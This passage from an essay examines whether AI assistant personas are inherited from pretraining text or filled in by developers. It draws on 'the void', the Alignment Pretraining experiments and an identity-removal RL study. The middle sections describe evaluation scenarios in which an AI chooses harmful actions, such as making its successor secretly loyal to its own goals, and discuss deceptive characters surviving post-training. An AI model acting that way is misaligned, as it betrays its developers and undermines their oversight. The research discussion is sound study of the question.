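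The second premise is therefore true, at least for an assistant's basic manner, but it is not enough to establish the conclusion. A few different examples can draw out a pirate instead of an assistant, so the persona depends on which examples someone chose. The word "only" in the conclusion obscures that choice.

### A role nobody had written

The opposing argument starts from janus's essay *Simulators*, which separates the network from the characters it simulates. In *Janus' Simulators* (2023), Scott Alexander argues that if GPT-3 writes that it likes a user, the statement is neither sincere nor a lie, because it belongs to a character. If the same network were simulating Darth Vader, it would write threats to destroy the user. Alexander describes post-training as punishing the network for simulating bad characters until it simulates only one, the helpful, harmless and honest Assistant.

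The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, an essay of about 17,000 words, asks what a network can do if nobody has properly written that character. The argument has four steps:

1. A base model predicts what a speaker will write from what it can infer about the speaker.
2. When developers first specified a helpful AI assistant, no such assistant existed, so the pre-training text contained no records of one.
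3. The specification was thin. It listed a few virtues and left most of the character open.
4. Models therefore had to fill in the rest, and later models could fill it in from what people had written about the earlier ones.

In the discussion of *the void*, nostalgebraist writes that most and perhaps all of the noticeable traits of today's assistants come either from choices people made early on, "perhaps thoughtlessly", or from models filling the gaps people left. On this view, even the Assistant's belief that it is an AI was a choice, though probably the right one for honesty's sake.

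The way developers build a chatbot can make early choices last. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators* points out that reinforcement learning needs an assistant to work with. Developers therefore first prompt a base model to play a chatbot, then reward and punish it until this character becomes the default. A trait that nobody considered when writing the prompt may survive as long as judges don't mark it down.

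#### Objections to the argument

The second step is too strong if it means that the early models had no precedent for the Assistant. Their corpus contained partial precedents, such as film robots, customer-service scripts and conversations with Amazon's Alexa, but no example of a machine that could discuss nearly anything in writing.

In *Humans Are Voids Too*, Kind (2025) replies that people also speak through characters, for example when they act or adjust their speech to suit their company. If so, being constructed doesn't make the Assistant unusually empty. But one person's characters all have to serve the same needs, such as food and friendship, which limits how much they can differ, whereas a base model's characters share no such needs.

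Another reader thinks the argument fits Claude less well, because Anthropic's constitution describes a character in detail and the same principles guide every comparison. This reader suggests that developers test the argument by training a model to be Abraham Lincoln and judging its answers by their consistency with what he wrote and what others wrote about him. Lincoln was a real person, so the character should be coherent. If the Lincoln model lacked some of the Assistant's odd behaviour, a plausible cause of that behaviour would be that the Assistant's character was written in too little detail.

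nostalgebraist recommends writing the character more fully and making character training the main stage of post-training, so that helpfulness and refusals follow from who the character is. One reader objects that developers may have had a good reason for their short list of virtues. They felt entitled to remove obvious harms, but much less entitled to decide who a new person should be.

*The Artificial Self* takes a position between the two arguments. It says that developers have considerable influence over the identities AIs adopt, though less than many people think, because incoherent or extremely underspecified identities are unstable while others are probably stable. If that is right, a thinly described identity may soon become more specific, but the position doesn't predict that it will become a courteous consultant.

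The arguments from inheritance and from the void are more compatible than they seem. Inheritance accounts for the Assistant's patience and tidy explanations, while the void explains why the pre-training text couldn't determine which of these traits would end up in the same character, or what else that character would be like.

### Chatbots in the pre-training text

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 changed the situation that *the void* describes, in which a base model had to invent an assistant. The web now contains chatbot transcripts, articles about chatbots and complaints about their habits, and newer base models can learn the character from them. This makes the Assistant more likely to appear but no less distorted, because the text reflects traits that developers trained into earlier chatbots.

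#### Stories about good and bad AI

For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. The first learned from 500 billion tokens of ordinary web text and 50 billion tokens of more selective material. For the second, the team filtered out most writing about AI, which affected about 9% of the web text. The other two learned from the unfiltered text plus AI-written news articles, research papers, science fiction and other documents, which made up about 1% of the total. For one version, these documents described AIs that behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and for the other, AIs that behaved well.

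The team then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The added documents covered the situations in the questions drawn from articles but not in those drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action.

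| Pre-training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and that effect extended to situations the examples hadn't covered. This fits the fourth step of nostalgebraist's argument well. The architecture and the request to be an AI assistant stayed the same, but the text about AI strongly influenced what kind of assistant the model predicted.

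The evidence that bad stories make models worse is weaker. Each question had two options, and the team presented them in both orders, so a model that guessed would choose the bad action 50% of the time. The 51% result could mean that the added documents made the model's choices closer to random, not that they biased it toward bad actions. Filtering removed both neutral and frightening writing about AI, so the improvement to 31% doesn't show which of them mattered.

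Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, which included 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When the system prompt asked for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The team suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

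These results bear on a disagreement about *the void*. A commenter called evhub accepts most of the essay but doubts that writing about future AI risks substantially affects models. Another reader replies that many different characters, including deceptive ones, could pass the same post-training, and that text about AI may determine which one a model ends up with. The results support this reply, because differences in pre-training text survived identical post-training. The evidence for evhub's view is mixed. Spreading stories about bad AIs throughout training didn't leave the finished model worse than the ordinary one, but when Tice and colleagues added such stories only late in base-model training, models could stay worse even after post-training.

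Good examples also worked when they came late. Models trained on them only in the last 1% of base-model training chose the bad action 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for models trained on them throughout. A developer could therefore give an existing base model a better-behaved assistant with little extra training, but that assistant would be as much the developer's work as one made in post-training.

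The models were small, the team trained each version only once, and a choice between two written options is weak evidence about tone. A similar experiment could add or remove polite chatbot transcripts and then count the model's apologies.

#### Base models that already answer

A base model trained on chatbot transcripts might answer as the Assistant as soon as its input looks like a chat, without the sample conversations that Anthropic's models needed in 2021. But the base models in the mathematics results, which came out in 2025, still needed a short prompt or some examples to do well. This suggests that newer base models don't always adopt the persona without such help, though wrong answers can have causes other than a missing persona.

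The term "base model" has also become less exact. Tice and colleagues included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions before post-training to familiarize their models with the test format. When a recent base model answers like an assistant, it may have learned to do so from transcripts on the web or from exercises its developer added. To separate these causes, researchers could train one model on text from before November 2022 and another on an equal amount of text from after, add no exercises, and give both the same bare transcript to continue.

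### Blunt judges and courteous judges

A thought experiment helps to compare the two arguments. Two copies of one base model get the same prompt to answer questions and the same training, except that the judges for one copy value courtesy and the judges for the other value bluntness.

Suppose that 80% of the model's answers are courteous at first and 20% are blunt. Each panel's favourite manner earns 0.2 more reward, and β, the cost of moving away from the starting point, is 0.1. The favoured answers then gain a factor of exp(2) ≈ 7.39, which gives

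courteous judges: (0.80 × 7.39) / (0.80 × 7.39 + 0.20) ≈ 97% courteous,

blunt judges: (0.20 × 7.39) / (0.20 × 7.39 + 0.80) ≈ 65% blunt.

The difference between 97% and 65% comes from the corpus, which favoured courtesy, so the same reward advantage led to a larger share of courteous answers than of blunt ones. But the judges still decided which manner became the usual one. For 97% of the answers to be blunt, bluntness would have to earn about 0.48 more reward instead of 0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, judges would then prefer the blunt answer 62% of the time instead of 55%, so a modest change in their preferences can outweigh even a clear bias in the corpus.

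Both copies would probably still explain things clearly and stay on the subject. Traits that appear under either panel are the most likely to be inherited, whereas the customer-service manner would come mostly from one panel's preferences.

If a third panel had no preferences, every answer would earn the same reward, and the formula would return the original mixture, in which four in five answers are courteous and the fifth is blunt. That mixture isn't an undistorted Assistant, because it isn't a single character. Training produces a consistent character only if somebody prefers it. A default persona can therefore be more or less distorted, depending on whose interests its traits serve, but it always serves some purpose.

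The closest real experiment is the open character training by Maiya and colleagues, who gave the same models sarcastic, loving and malicious personas. Training with the loving constitution also made models from three developers much more alike, so deliberate training overrode much of the earlier difference between them. However, the researchers used written constitutions instead of panels of judges, and their models already had an assistant's voice.

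The two arguments' predictions differ most for traits that neither panel considered. For example, the blunt copy might also swear or distrust experts. Researchers could test where these habits come from by removing all writing about AI before pre-training. The habits should remain if the copy inherits them from blunt people in the corpus, but many should disappear if it uses sarcastic film robots to fill in a thinly described AI character.

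### Models trained not to call themselves AI

Another way to look for a natural persona is to take away the Assistant's identity as an AI and see who appears. The author of the forum post *What am I, if not an AI?* (2026) did this with two small post-trained models, Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Reinforcement learning on about 200 questions about identity rewarded them for not presenting themselves as AI, without saying what they should be instead. GPT-5.4 mini scored the answers, and the reward was

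0.6 × avoidance of AI self-reference + 0.2 × engagement + 0.2 × coherence.

Mistral usually presented itself as Maria, a Catholic woman who had immigrated to the United States or whose parents had, though her name and country of origin sometimes varied. Llama's personas varied more, but most were outdoorsy, working-class Americans. When asked about an ordinary day, Llama consistently described the life of a park ranger called Emily. When the models were told that they weren't human either, Mistral said it was a house cat and Llama chose various wild animals.

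The two models revealed different characters, which fits the idea that each model fills a gap with whatever its own training makes likely. If the Assistant were a thin layer over one natural character, the two might have been similar. The results don't show that the Maria character already existed in Mistral, since they come from one training run per model, sampled many times, and another run could have produced a different character. Commenters also suspected that the reward influenced the answers, and the author agrees that its engagement score is part of the reason the later ones read like autobiographies. Without that score, the models had given flat denials and evasive answers.

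The training also changed how the models answered 40 political and social questions. The original models avoided taking sides, while the retrained ones answered directly and leaned more progressive on most topics. One commenter suggests that the models dropped the Assistant's neutrality along with its identity. If so, political caution is part of the same character as being an AI, but a reward for engaging answers could also have discouraged neutral ones.

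Because both models had already been through post-training, the experiment shows only what remains when one trait is removed, not what a base model would have been like without an assistant. A commenter tried a more direct test on Talkie, a "vintage" language model that has no concept of AI. Its answers identified it as a lawyer or a physician. This is one reader's report of a few answers, but it fits the first premise of the inheritance argument, because even without that concept, the model answered as a professional whom people consult for advice.
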